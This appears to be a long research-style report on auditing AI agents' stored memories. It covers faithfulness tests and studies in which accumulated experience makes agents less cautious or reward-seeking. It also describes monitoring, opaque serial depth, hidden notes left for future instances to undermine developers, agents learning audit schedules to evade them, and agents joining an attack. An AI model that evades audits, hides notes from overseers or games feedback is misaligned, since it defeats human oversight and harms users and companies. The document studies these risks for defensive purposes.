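The log for 2 April shows that record C reached the model just before the agent bought the uncertified helmets. The timing suggests that C caused the purchase, but the model might have bought the cheapest helmets anyway. The request didn't mention certification, and a model that reads a price list may choose the lowest price by default. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues call a recorded path from a text to a decision a "candidate" link unless other evidence establishes that the text supports the decision.

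Similarity between a record and an action is also weak evidence that the record caused the action. Agents tend to repeat their stored outputs when a new request resembles a stored one, but some of this "experience following" might happen without any memory, because the same model often gives similar answers to similar requests.

### The agent's own explanation

The auditor could ask the agent why it chose that supplier. The model would answer in a new call, using whatever text the program gave it, and would normally have no access to the calculations behind the earlier choice. If that text includes record C, the answer "the user prefers the cheapest supplier" would sound convincing whether or not C affected the choice.

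Reasoning the model wrote before the purchase is somewhat better evidence, but it can also mislead. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) illustrates this with a model that answers yes to any question about prime numbers, whatever reasoning comes first, even reasoning that lists 6 as a prime.

An agent can also be wrong about whether it has memories at all. In a post called *my system denied having memories even though they were*, a user describes reminding her assistant that she had completed a course on AI safety. It replied that it had no memory of earlier conversations. The log of that call contains 5,713 characters of extra system text, including stored memories. This single anecdote doesn't establish how often such denials occur. Some systems, such as AutoSkill, are also designed to discourage disclosure.

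### Removing, replacing and contradicting a record

An auditor needs an experiment to measure memory faithfulness, which is how well a record's readable content matches its actual effect. The auditor restores the model, prompt and store to their state on 2 April and connects the agent to a copy of the ordering tool that places no real orders. The auditor then runs the helmet request many times with record C unchanged and many times with it altered, keeping everything else the same.

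| Change to record C | Text the model receives instead | What a change in purchases would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it | Nothing | The choice depends on the record, though perhaps only on some text being there |
| Replace it | "User prefers morning deliveries" | The choice depends on what C contains |
| Contradict it | "User prefers certified suppliers, whatever the price" | The choice follows the content when the content is reversed |

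The effect of a record r on an action a is the difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(a with r) − P(a without r)

Suppose the agent chooses the cheapest supplier in 18 of 20 runs with record C and in 5 of 20 runs without it. The effect is 18/20 − 5/20 = 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65.

This describes the agent's general tendency, but the auditor may also want to know whether C caused the actual order. If the two rates are exact, 90 of every 100 runs with C end with the cheapest supplier, and 25 would without it. C must therefore have changed at least 65 of those 90 purchases. It can't have changed more than 75, because only 75 of the 100 runs would have ended with another supplier without it. So the chance that C made the difference on 2 April is between 72% and 83%.

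By this test, record C is fairly faithful even though it misdescribes the user, because it pushes the agent towards cheap suppliers, as a reader would expect. If C also made the agent skip its check of delivery dates, that effect would be unfaithful, because the record isn't about delivery. The auditor would find this only by comparing the agent's other actions as well as its choice of supplier.

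The result also depends on where the auditor removes the record. In the earlier retrieval example, the context window had room for one record, and C narrowly ranked above B. Deleting C from the store would bring B into the prompt, so any change in the agent's purchases would reflect both the loss of C and the addition of B's safety rule. The auditor should remove C from the prompt to measure its effect alone, or delete it from the store and rerun the search to predict what deletion will do in practice.

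### How many runs are enough

Twenty runs of each kind give only a rough estimate. With n runs of each kind and observed rates p₁ and p₀, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n) = √(0.90 × 0.10/20 + 0.25 × 0.75/20) ≈ 0.12

The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 0.42 to 0.88. A method better suited to small samples gives 0.35 to 0.81. Either way, C very probably has a large effect, but the auditor can't tell whether the effect is nearer 0.4 or 0.8.

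Detecting smaller effects takes far more runs. If a record raised the rate of cheap purchases from 25% to 35%, the auditor would need about 330 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If the auditor tested 100 records with no effect, about five would appear to have one at the usual 95% confidence level, so the auditor should retest any suspicious record with fresh runs.

### Records that substitute for or depend on one another

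After the helmets arrived, the store also held record D, "Ordered twelve safety helmets from the cheapest supplier". For the next order of safety equipment, either C or D alone might be enough to make the agent buy cheaply. If so, removing one at a time would show no effect for either.

Other records affect an action only in combination. Suppose one record is "Suppliers whose codes start with N need no certificate check" and another is "Northgate's code is N14". Neither record by itself would lead the agent to buy from Northgate, but the two together could. The table gives invented probabilities of an uncertified purchase for both cases.

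| Records the model receives | C and D as substitutes | The two Northgate records |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Only the first | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Only the second | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If the auditor starts with both substitutes, removing one doesn't change the rate, but removing both lowers it by 0.65. With the Northgate records, removing either one or both lowers the rate by 0.65, so the separate effects add up to twice the joint effect.

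One common remedy is to average a record's effect over every order in which the records could be added. This gives 0.325 for each record in both cases. The shares now add up correctly, but the auditor can no longer tell from them whether deleting one record would be enough. To find out, the auditor has to test the combinations of records. Ten records have 1,024 combinations, which would take 20,480 runs at 20 runs each. The auditor can reduce this number by using logs to narrow the list to records that reached the model. The auditor can also remove records in groups and examine only the groups that have an effect.

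Some effects may build up across a whole store. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues object in *Remembering More, Risking More* that safety evaluations usually cover a single task, while memory from earlier tasks can affect later, unrelated ones. To test for such effects, an auditor could run the same request with copies of the store from different dates and with an empty store. A difference in the agent's actions would show that the accumulated records affect them, but not which records are responsible.

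### Raw and condensed experience

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest experiments of this kind. It studies agents that store experience from past tasks without changing the model's weights. This experience can be raw, meaning step-by-step records of successful runs, or condensed, meaning short lessons that a model has drawn from successes and failures, such as advice to look up an exact name when search results are ambiguous.

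The researchers altered one kind of experience at a time and measured how often the agent still succeeded. They emptied the raw records, shuffled their steps, or replaced them with runs from unrelated tasks. They emptied the condensed lessons, corrupted key words, or replaced the lessons with irrelevant statements or meaningless symbols. The experiments covered four agent systems and nine sets of tasks, with models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families.

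The clearest contrast came from a group of agents that shared a memory system called G-Memory while doing 134 simulated household tasks in ALFWorld. The table also includes results for a single agent that used a system called ExpeL to answer two sets of 100 questions that require combining several facts. Each range spans the results for the different alterations.

| Task | Model | Unaltered | Raw experience altered | Condensed experience altered |
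|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 78.4% | 47.8% with unrelated runs | 77.6% with meaningless symbols |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Qwen3-32B | 62% | 63% to 65% | 63% to 65% |
| Musique | Qwen3-32B | 48% | 43% to 47% | 44% to 47% |

In ALFWorld, the agents completed 41 fewer tasks when the researchers substituted unrelated runs, but only one fewer when they replaced the lessons with symbols. GPT-5.2 also depended heavily on raw experience. Its score fell from 75.4% to 47.0% when the researchers shuffled the steps of the agents' own past runs. On HotpotQA, another set of questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53 with ExpeL and between 47 and 56 with altered lessons. Neither kind of experience mattered much for the questions in the table, perhaps because the model could answer them about as well from its own knowledge.

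Zhao and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, each with lessons it had written itself. The larger models solved more tasks but were still much less sensitive to changes in the lessons than to changes in the raw records.

A third system, ReasoningBank, stores only condensed lessons. Removing them lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols had little effect on success and sometimes raised it slightly. The benefit may therefore have come partly from the presence of a block of text, whatever it contained, which a test that only removed the lessons would not have shown.

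### Do agents really ignore condensed records?

There are several reasons not to conclude from these results that record C, a condensed record, would have had little effect on the helmet order.

A small change in the success rate doesn't prove that a record had no effect. If the runs are independent, the difference between two rates near 78% on 134 tasks is uncertain by about ten percentage points each way, so the test could have missed a modest effect from the lessons. Replacing the original runs with unrelated ones may overstate how much the agents relied on the originals, because it both removes a helpful example and adds a distracting one.

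An agent's overall success rate can also stay the same when stored lessons help on some tasks and hurt on others. Zhao and colleagues collected cases where an agent succeeded without condensed lessons and failed with them. In one, a user asked what refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022. A stored lesson advised against opening an order's details if the total was already visible. The agent cited this advice, didn't open the order, and reported a refund of $2,126.32. Without the lessons, it opened a different order and reported $365.42, which was scored as correct. That score is doubtful, because another example in the paper dates the same order to May 2023. Some such differences will be due to chance, but the agent's reasoning suggests that the lesson affected what it did. Counting how often the agent opened the order would be a more direct test than judging its final answer.

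The content of a record probably matters more than its length. A capable model may already check ambiguous names without being told, so storing that advice adds little, but it can't follow a particular company's purchasing rules unless a record supplies them. Short, specific instructions had large effects in two studies described earlier. *Governance Decay* restored a rule to a summary, and Xu and colleagues tested planted records. Record C is more like these instructions than like general advice.

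Condensed records can also seriously harm performance. *Useful memories become faulty* describes a test in which GPT-5.4 received correct solutions to ARC-AGI problems, puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, and a program repeatedly condensed these solutions into stored lessons. With the lessons, the model failed 54% of the problems it had previously solved without memory. That figure may overstate the damage, because the test started from past successes and the model might have failed some of them on a second attempt anyway. Condensing the same solutions on a different schedule produced different lessons, which suggests that the rewriting caused the harm. An agent that kept a selection of raw records did at least as well as every condensing system in the comparison.

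Zhao and colleagues count an agent as faithful to its experience if altering the experience significantly changes its behaviour. That test isn't enough for oversight, because an agent passes it even when a lesson reliably makes it fail at tasks, or when a note about a user's hobbies leads it to loosen the settings of an unrelated tool. An inspector also needs to know whether people would expect the change from reading the record.

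### Looking inside the model

Methods that examine a model's internals could help explain why altering a record does or doesn't change an action. Zhao and colleagues tried one based on integrated gradients, a technique that estimates how strongly each part of the input influences the output. They divided the prompt into system instructions, condensed lessons, raw experience and the current task's history. They then used an approximation that needs less computation and measures how sensitive the model's prediction is to small changes in each token's embedding.

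In Qwen3 models running ExpeL on ALFWorld, condensed lessons scored low across the layers and raw experience scored moderately throughout. The current task's history scored highest in the later layers. This agrees with the intervention results and suggests that the models give more weight to recent events than to stored advice.

The method has three limitations. It examined only the prompt just before the agent's final action. If record C had led the purchasing agent to open only the cheapest supplier's catalogue, the final choice would appear to depend on the catalogue, which by then is part of the current history. Rerunning the task from the start without C would capture its whole effect, including any influence on which catalogue the agent opened. The score is also an average over all the tokens in a section, so one decisive word in a long list of lessons could barely change it. Finally,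 the method needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model usually lacks.

### Memory monitoring

Ben Rank and Maksym Andriushchenko have argued that memory faithfulness and memory monitoring will probably become separate research subjects. Developers can already use one model to monitor another's reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. Stored records give the monitor an overview of what the agent has learned and assumed over many tasks, some of which may not appear in its reasoning about the current task.

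For the purchasing agent, a monitor could have compared record C with A and B on 1 April and flagged the missing safety rule without waiting for a bad order. But reading a record's text is useful only if the record affects the agent roughly as the text suggests. Otherwise the monitor will raise alarms about records the agent ignores and approve records whose effects nobody would guess from the text.

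A company could have the monitor read every new record and run intervention tests on a sample. Testing one record on one request, as in the helmet example, takes 40 runs. That might be practical for short purchases, but not for tasks that take an agent several hours. The company should be careful about rewarding the agent for records that the monitor approves, since the agent might learn to write reassuring notes and rely on something else, such as its order history. Repeating the tests on a fixed set of requests could give some warning of this, because the notes would affect the agent's purchases less and less.

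## How accumulated memory can change an agent's goals and conduct

The tests described so far examine one record and one action. The company may also want to know whether its purchasing agent, after six months of orders, still refuses the requests it refused on its first day. An agent's accumulated records can together shift its behaviour even if no single record looks wrong and the model's weights never change.

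### The argument, premise by premise

Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, gives a general version of the argument. Alignment here means the fit between what an agent pursues and what the people responsible for it want. The argument has four steps:

1. Companies will let agents keep what they learn, because this makes the agents more useful.
2. Some of what an agent learns affects what it pursues and how it treats people, as well as how efficiently it works.
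3. Nobody can neatly separate these two kinds of learning in advance.
4. An agent that behaved well in tests before deployment may therefore behave differently later.

For the first step, Herd compares an agent without memory to a person with amnesia who can't learn anything new. Such a person could do simple office work from written instructions, but would never learn that people often reverse two fields on a form. An agent without memory also has to solve the same problem from scratch each time, with a new chance of failure. This premise has held up well. In April 2025, Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term learning, but systems such as MUSE-Autoskill now write and merge their own skills.

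The second step is more contentious. Herd contrasts harmless learning, such as learning that a certain report belongs in a certain folder, with coming to believe that language model agents are a type of person. An agent that stored this belief could keep its values of being helpful, harmless and honest towards people but apply them to other agents too. Herd compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian after finding out where meat comes from.

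This supports the claim that memory can change what an agent does, which record C already illustrates. A stronger claim is that memory can give an agent new goals, which it would then pursue across unrelated tasks. Herd thinks this could happen if an agent reflects on its values and saves its conclusions, so that the values gradually become more consistent. He assumes the result would be hard to predict, but not that it would be bad. His evidence is anecdotal and consists of reports of chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and groups of models that talked one another into radical statements. He says he has not looked into these reports closely, and he proposes testing the idea with existing memory systems in text-based virtual worlds.

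### DeChant's four risks

DeChant lists four risks of episodic memory: deception, unwanted retention of knowledge, unpredictability, and improved situational awareness. All four can arise even if the agent's goals don't change.

To sustain a deception, an agent has to remember both what it did and what it told people. If the purchasing agent hid uncertified orders for months, it would need to keep track of how it had explained each invoice. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4 used strategic deception about three times as often with a text scratchpad as without one. But the scratchpad also gave the model room to reason, so this is weak evidence about long-term memory.

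Unwanted retention is a problem even with a perfectly obedient agent. One member of a household could use a robot's memories to spy on another, or a government could demand them to look for political dissent.

Memory also makes an agent less predictable, because nobody knows before deployment which events it will store or how it will use them. In DeChant's example, a household robot sees its owner borrow sugar from the apartment next door. It later enters that apartment by itself to get sugar, because it didn't understand that the owner had asked permission. DeChant also cites research in which several hundred examples in a prompt overrode a model's safeguards, and suggests that retrieved memories could do the same by accident.

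Situational awareness is an agent's knowledge of its own circumstances, including whether someone is testing it. An agent could learn from its records when safety audits usually take place or what they contain. This would help it evade them, though it would still need a reason to do so.

### Three ways an agent's goals could change

One way memory can change an agent's goals and conduct is by letting it learn from tasks that nobody selected for that purpose. Before releasing a model, its developer can remove training tasks that reward bad conduct. After release, the agent's users choose the tasks. If the company praises the purchasing agent for every saving, its memory will fill up with examples in which a low price earned approval. People respond to such rewards too, and those who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time.

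An agent could also change its goals by reasoning about them. Researchers use the term value systematisation for when an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. A person does this when they move from everyday morality to utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total wellbeing they produce. That person might come to care more about animals, or become willing to do terrible things to increase the total. In Record C, the agent did this on a small scale and by accident when it replaced a habit and a rule with one simple preference that contradicts the rule. An agent without memory would lose such a conclusion at the end of the conversation.

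Researchers disagree about whether agents would question their goals. An agent can plan how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile. But good planning includes dropping subgoals that aren't worth the effort, and an agent could apply the same kind of reasoning to the goals that people set for it.

Third, goals can spread from one running copy of a model, or instance, to another. Several instances of Claude Code can already work from one shared file of project notes, so a conclusion one instance saves can reach the rest. The three processes could also reinforce one another. For example, a purchasing agent might learn from praise to favour low prices, turn this into a general principle, and save it where the company's other agents would read it.

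### Values that spread through a shared store

In *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, published in May 2025 by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, Alex Mallen argued that some values are especially likely to spread through a shared memory store. An instance that only pursues its current task has no reason to influence later instances. One that pursues long-term influence does, because later instances with the same values could continue its work. Such values should therefore enter the store more often than their rarity would suggest, and Mallen considers many of them dangerous.

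In Mallen's example, a model sometimes objects to how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does nothing lasting about this, but occasionally it saves a striking note that people can't read, to make later instances care more about the issue. Those instances might eventually care enough to try to take power over the developer, perhaps by secretly corrupting the training data for future models. Mallen acknowledges that their motive might be justified.

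Whether a value spreads depends on three quantities. Let w be the average number of notes that an affected instance writes, n the number of later instances that read each note, and p the chance that a reader adopts the value. Each affected instance then produces, on average, this many new ones:

w × n × p

The value spreads if the result is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With invented figures of 0.5 notes, 20 readers and a 5% chance of adoption, the result is 0.5. With 200 readers it is 5.

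Mallen called the risk "currently speculative", because there were no clear examples and nobody knew what kind of memory would carry the values. Critics also reply that selection among text memories is weaker than selection in training, because training adjusts a model's weights over a huge number of trials and a text memory doesn't change them. If training didn't produce a power-seeking model, a few saved sentences probably won't either. Records that are useful immediately should also spread faster than those that serve a plan months away. On this view, shared stores are more likely to spread cheating and careless work than long-term attempts to gain power.

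Defenders of Mallen's argument can answer that deployment, unlike training, encourages long-term thinking. Almost nothing an agent does in a training exercise matters after the exercise ends. A deployed agent may work on a project that continues for months, and its successors' goals will affect how that project turns out.

The evidence from actual models is limited. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that Apollo Research had found an early version of the model sometimes left hidden notes for future instances of itself to try to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed. Anthropic attributed them largely to the early version's excessive deference to its instructions, and said it had addressed this before release. The case shows that a model can write such notes, but it doesn't show that later instances would adopt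 the values in them.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a clearer case of bad conduct spreading between agents. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that used the unsanctioned board mentioned earlier joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be understanding how an evaluation scored them. This fits the critics' prediction better than Mallen's, since the agents spread a way to do well on the current task. They also influenced one another within days, through messages, so the incident provides little evidence about values that persist in a store for months.

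### Does safety decline as memory accumulates?

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they learn from their own work. In one experiment, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a standard set of programming problems three times and condensed its experience into strategies. With these strategies available, the agent's refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the rate at which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

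A second experiment used 40 short histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each history listed past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. Across seven models, the agents copied actions that had earned good feedback, against the interests of the user or the business, in 72% of cases on average. Without the histories, they never did so. One medical agent had records of good feedback for reassuring patients, and it told a person with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths. The researchers wrote these histories for the test, so the 72% figure measures how easily past feedback can mislead a model, not how often it would in ordinary use.

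They also let a simulated customer service agent build up its own history over 100 rounds and tested it with ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable for 50 rounds and then suddenly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then associated refunds with high ratings. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the general mechanism, in which an agent saves runs that earned good feedback and later retrieves them because a new request is similar.

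The coding experiment could not show whether the strategies themselves caused the decline, because the longer prompt might have distracted the model. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents gathered experience only from harmless web and household tasks, then received harmful requests. For comparison, the researchers replaced the experience with extra system instructions of the same length. The table shows how often agents carried out harmful requests in a web browser.

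| Model | No experience | With experience | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The longer instructions had little effect, so the content of the experience seems to be responsible. Claude's increase is small enough to be due to chance. But in a related test with a fixed memory, the rate rose for all seven models on all three sets of harmful tasks, which would be unlikely by chance.

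Zhao and colleagues examined cases where an agent became unsafe after reading its stored experience. Most of the records described how to do a task, such as opening a container and placing an object inside, and did not cover when to refuse. Retrieving more of these records at once made the agent less safe.

Part of the measured decline in safety reflects an increase in skill. In these cases, the agent may have been no more willing to do harm than before, but experience had taught it the right output format, so it could complete a harmful task it had previously failed. This explained 39% of the cases for Claude on household tasks, and between 18% and 33% for the other models.

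The newer study, which also used ReasoningBank, found that the content of the lessons made agents more likely to carry out harmful requests. This complicates the earlier finding that ReasoningBank's lessons mattered little for success at ordinary tasks. Lessons can apparently make an agent more likely to act even when they add little skill, so a test of ordinary performance could miss their effect on safety.

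### Separating memory from changing circumstances

An agent can also cause more trouble over time because its work becomes more sensitive. Al-Tawaha and colleagues illustrate this with 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, an energy company, in the period before its collapse. As they worked through the messages, an email agent with memory and one without both committed more and more violations.

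To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers saved a copy of the agent's memory after every 200 interactions. They then ran the agent with each copy on the same 40 requests, without letting it save anything new, and ran each request again with no memory. They counted a violation only if the agent was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and if they could trace the unsafe content to a stored record. In one example, an office assistant at a medical practice answers a diabetic patient's question with details from another diabetic patient's file.

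In two fictional workplaces, a medical practice and a university registrar's office, the violation rate reached 30% to 50% for memory systems that searched widely through old records, but stayed at roughly 10% to 20% for a system that kept only recent ones. Summaries tended to increase violations because they could merge details from separate cases. The rate usually still rose as memory accumulated when the interactions were shuffled, so the amount stored mattered more than the order.

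The 40 requests came from a set that had already caused trouble in a trial run, so these rates overstate the risk of an ordinary request. Randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates. The measure also counts only harm, so it leaves out any violations that memory prevented.

The researchers also tested agents that work inside a user's computer, using newer models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In one case, the agent wrote a script to check a system's health and saved a note on how to do it. When it followed the note in a later session, it exposed passwords. The researchers kept notes like this one fixed and varied only the amount of unrelated, harmless memory around them, from none to 20,000 tokens. Violations rose in all seven combinations of model and platform, with the smallest increase in Opus 4.6, and no agent flagged the unsafe behaviour. The extra text may have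 drawn attention away from safety instructions, or frequent mentions of settings and passwords may have made exposing them seem normal, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

*MemEvoBench* (2026) likewise found that unsafe responses fell substantially when the researchers removed a store built to represent an agent's accumulated history. Results were similar with A-MEM. Because the researchers built the history themselves, the test shows how a bad history affects an agent but not how often agents acquire one.

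A related kind of test checks whether an agent continues misconduct it finds in earlier work. The UK's AI Security Institute has given models the record of a research project that an agent had already begun to sabotage, to see whether they continue the sabotage and whether their stated reasoning matches their actions. Early results suggest that frontier models sometimes continue. Such tests are hard to make realistic, because a model may recognise that it didn't write the earlier steps, or may play along with the role it has been given. An equivalent test for the purchasing agent would be to show it record D, the order for uncertified helmets, and see whether it repeats the mistake or reports it.

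Together, these experiments give good evidence that stored experience can make agents less cautious, but much weaker evidence that it can give them new goals. Most of the agents were too willing to follow a harmful request or careless with private information. The customer service agent comes closest to a change of goal, since it began to seek high ratings at the company's expense, but it did so in a single simulated history.

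### Why tests before deployment can miss these changes

A test with an empty store can't detect any effect of accumulated records. Developers can fill a store with invented records, but they may not reproduce the process that shapes a real one. In a real store, the agent retrieves some records often and rewrites others, and it bases new records on what survives. Redwood Research makes this point specifically about shared stores. A store of invented records could match a real one in size and still lack the long causal history that made certain records dominant.

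Small accidents can also make similar memory stores diverge widely, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment with a false financial figure. The customer service agent would have passed a test that stopped after 50 rounds.

Rare changes are hard to catch. Suppose one memory store in 1,000 leads its agent to behave dangerously within a year. A developer who simulated a year for 100 stores would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, because 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. If 5,000 companies then used the agent, each with its own store, about five would have an agent that behaved dangerously within a year.

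Testing before deployment is still worthwhile because it can show how a model responds to histories like those Shao and colleagues wrote. It may also predict later conduct fairly well if the agent's memory is small and consists of text. It becomes less reliable as an agent accumulates months of records and those records influence more of its decisions.

### Repeated tests, resets, separate stores and limits

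The company could apply the method of Al-Tawaha and colleagues to a copy of the purchasing agent's store every month. This would detect changes that come from real use, but detecting small changes would take many requests. For example, if unsafe answers rose from 2 out of 40 to 6 out of 40, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The customer service agent changed within ten rounds, so a monthly test could leave weeks of bad refunds undetected. The company could run extra tests after unusual activity in the memory store, such as a sudden rise in the agent's use of one record. Redwood Research also suggests asking the model whether its memory shows signs of spreading bad values. This could work early on, but a model that came to endorse those values as it read them might not report them.

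Periodic resets remove harmful records along with useful ones, including record B. The company could keep a short list of records that a person has approved and delete the rest. How much resets help depends on how quickly the agent changes. For the office assistants, violations rose gradually as the store grew, so resets would keep them down. For the agents that Zhao and colleagues tested, safety fell sharply at the start and then stayed low, so a monthly reset would give only brief protection. An agent that returns to the same tasks and the same praise may also relearn the same bad habits.

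Separate stores limit how far a bad record can spread. In the invented example above, reducing the readers of each note from 200 to 20 made a dangerous value die out. Separate stores for each patient would also have prevented the assistant from mixing up two files. But separation doesn't prevent drift within a single store, and agents can still influence one another through shared documents and code. Each agent also has to learn for itself what another already knows.

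The company could also restrict what the agent learns or how it uses that knowledge. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Storing examples of refusals also made agents safer, but Zhao and colleagues found that agents with these examples completed fewer harmless tasks.

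Al-Tawaha and colleagues tried checking retrieved records just before the model used them. Their check caught 97% to 98% of the violations, but its other scores imply that about half of its warnings were false. The company could respond to a warning by leaving out the suspect record or asking a person, but frequent false warnings would mean losing useful records or wasting people's time.

A stricter approach would let the agent save facts such as delivery addresses freely, but require approval for any record that affects what it may do or whose interests it serves. The third step of Herd's argument is an obstacle here, because someone has to recognise such a record when the agent writes it. The note about checking a system's health looked like ordinary technical advice, and record C looked like a minor preference about price.

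## Symbolic, natural-language and learned memory compared for oversight

A company that wants to approve important records before its agent uses them has to be able to tell what each record will do. How hard that is depends a lot on the form of the record. The purchasing agent could keep its safety rule, record B, as a row in a database, as a sentence or as a vector:

```
Database rule
    category             supplier_status    price_limit
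    safety equipment     certified          none

Sentence
    User said safety equipment must come from a certified
    supplier, whatever the price.

Vector
    [0.13, -0.82, 0.41, 0.07, -0.29, ...]
```

The numbers in the vector are invented, and a real vector would have thousands of them. The ordering program checks the database row before each purchase and rejects safety equipment from any supplier without a certificate. The model reads the sentence and works out what to do. The vector enters the model's calculations without first being turned into words.

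### The same tests for each form

| Test | Database rule | Sentence | Vector or weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person read it? | Yes, knowing the columns | Yes | No, though a decoder may recover part of it |
| Is its meaning fixed? | Yes, while a program applies it | No | No, it depends on the model |
| Can a program check it? | Yes | Roughly, with another model's help | Only through statistical tests |
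| Can the company remove it cleanly? | Yes, apart from derived records | Yes, apart from derived records and rewordings | Separate vectors, yes; shared weights, no |
| Is its influence bounded? | Yes, to what the program controls | No | No |
| Can someone copy it elsewhere? | To programs with the same categories | To almost any agent | Usually only to the same model |
| What does it cost in performance? | Whatever doesn't fit the columns | Space in the context window, and things that are hard to put into words | Exact details |

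People can read the database rule if they know what the columns mean, and anyone can read the sentence. NextMem's decoder recovered most of the words stored in its vectors, but the decoded text may not account for all of the vectors' effects.

The database rule has a fixed meaning because one program applies it in the same way to every order. If the agent copies the row into its prompt, the model has to interpret "certified" as it would in a sentence, and may interpret it differently after an upgrade. Someone still has to decide whether a flame-resistant jacket counts as safety equipment, but with a database they decide once, and the answer stays where other people can see it. The vector has no meaning apart from the model that uses it, so the same numbers could push one model towards certified suppliers and do nothing useful in another.

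A fixed meaning also allows automatic checks. A short program can confirm that every product has a category, that no two rules conflict and that no past order broke a rule. Checking whether sentences B and C conflict requires a model's judgement, which is fallible. Checking a vector requires a probe or repeated tests of the agent's behaviour, and both give only probabilities.

Deleting a database row leaves the other rows unchanged. Deleting a sentence from a text memory is just as simple, but the agent may have restated it elsewhere in words that a search would miss. The agent's operator can also delete a learned vector that is stored separately. But once several records have changed the same weights, the operator can't remove one record's effect without disturbing the effects of the others.

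The database rule can only block an order. The sentence, while in the context window, can affect anything the model writes. For example, notes about a user's private habits led agents to choose worse settings for unrelated tools. A vector can do the same. Changed weights affect every call, whether or not the program retrieved anything.

Someone can copy the sentence into almost any agent and expect it to have some effect. The row works only in a program that uses the same categories. Vectors usually work only in the model they were made for, although anyone who runs that model can copy them exactly.

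The performance drawbacks are harder to compare. The row has no column for the user's reasons, which would matter if the only certified supplier couldn't deliver for a month. A sentence can include those reasons, but it takes up space in the context window whenever the model reads it. A vector can take up less space there but may lose the supplier's name.

### The case for readable memory

An agent working over many steps has to carry information from one step to the next, and an ordinary agent does this through text. If its memory store also holds only text, a person can read the information that connects its steps, even when they are months apart. An agent that wanted to steer a company's money to one supplier over many orders would have to leave notes about its progress, which a reviewer could find. A single model call could still do harm, but it gets no feedback from the world, so it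 seems unlikely to complete a long project by itself.

This argument doesn't cover tendencies that training put into the model's weights, because those are present in every call without a note. If the model already favoured one supplier, each call could favour that supplier again without any record of it. Watching the text would be more likely to reveal plans that depend on what happened earlier, such as which invoices the agent had already explained away.

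Readable memory also lets a monitor see what an agent will bring to later tasks, in addition to its current reasoning and actions. What the agent decides to save may reveal its priorities better than its polite answers do, though this is still a conjecture.

A monitor can also examine what the agent retained instead of everything it saw. If an attacker spread a harmful lesson across hundreds of messages that each looked innocent, the monitor might still catch it in the conclusion the agent wrote down.

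### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) provides a way to quantify the idea of readable channels. A model performs many operations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence before it produces its next token. A long chain of reasoning, where each step depends on the previous one, therefore has to pass through the text the model writes.

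To measure this, they break a model's computation into simple operations on one or two numbers. The depth is the length of the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before it. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because four additions can happen at once, then two, then one. Adding n numbers has a depth of about log₂ n.

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest such chain that doesn't pass through anything people can read. Each token of written reasoning counts as readable, so the count starts again there. Strictly, the measure uses the shallowest way of computing the same result with a reasonable number of operations. Nobody can usually find that, so researchers calculate an upper limit. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion weights, reading a text of T tokens, the limit is

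11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

At the longest text the model accepts, this comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20.

A store of readable records doesn't change the figure, because each record the agent writes breaks the chain, but a store of vectors lets the chain continue from one order to the next. Suppose the purchasing agent ran on this model, read a vector before each order, processed it and wrote a new vector for the next order. After 200 orders, the chain could be 200 × 11,662, or about 2.3 million, operations long, and it would keep growing for as long as the agent ran. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the size of the model and the length of its text no longer limit the chain's length. Counting the writes to the store would give a limit, but they expect it to be too high to be reassuring.

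A low figure for opaque serial depth depends on which outputs count as readable. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) try to make that judgement possible before a developer trains a model. They count an output as interrupting opaque computation if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material people understand, nobody has added new symbols that people don't understand, and nobody has trained the model to use the words as a code for other kinds of data. Text notes, text summaries and text messages between agents meet these conditions, but stored activations and designs that repeatedly change the model's weights during a task do not.

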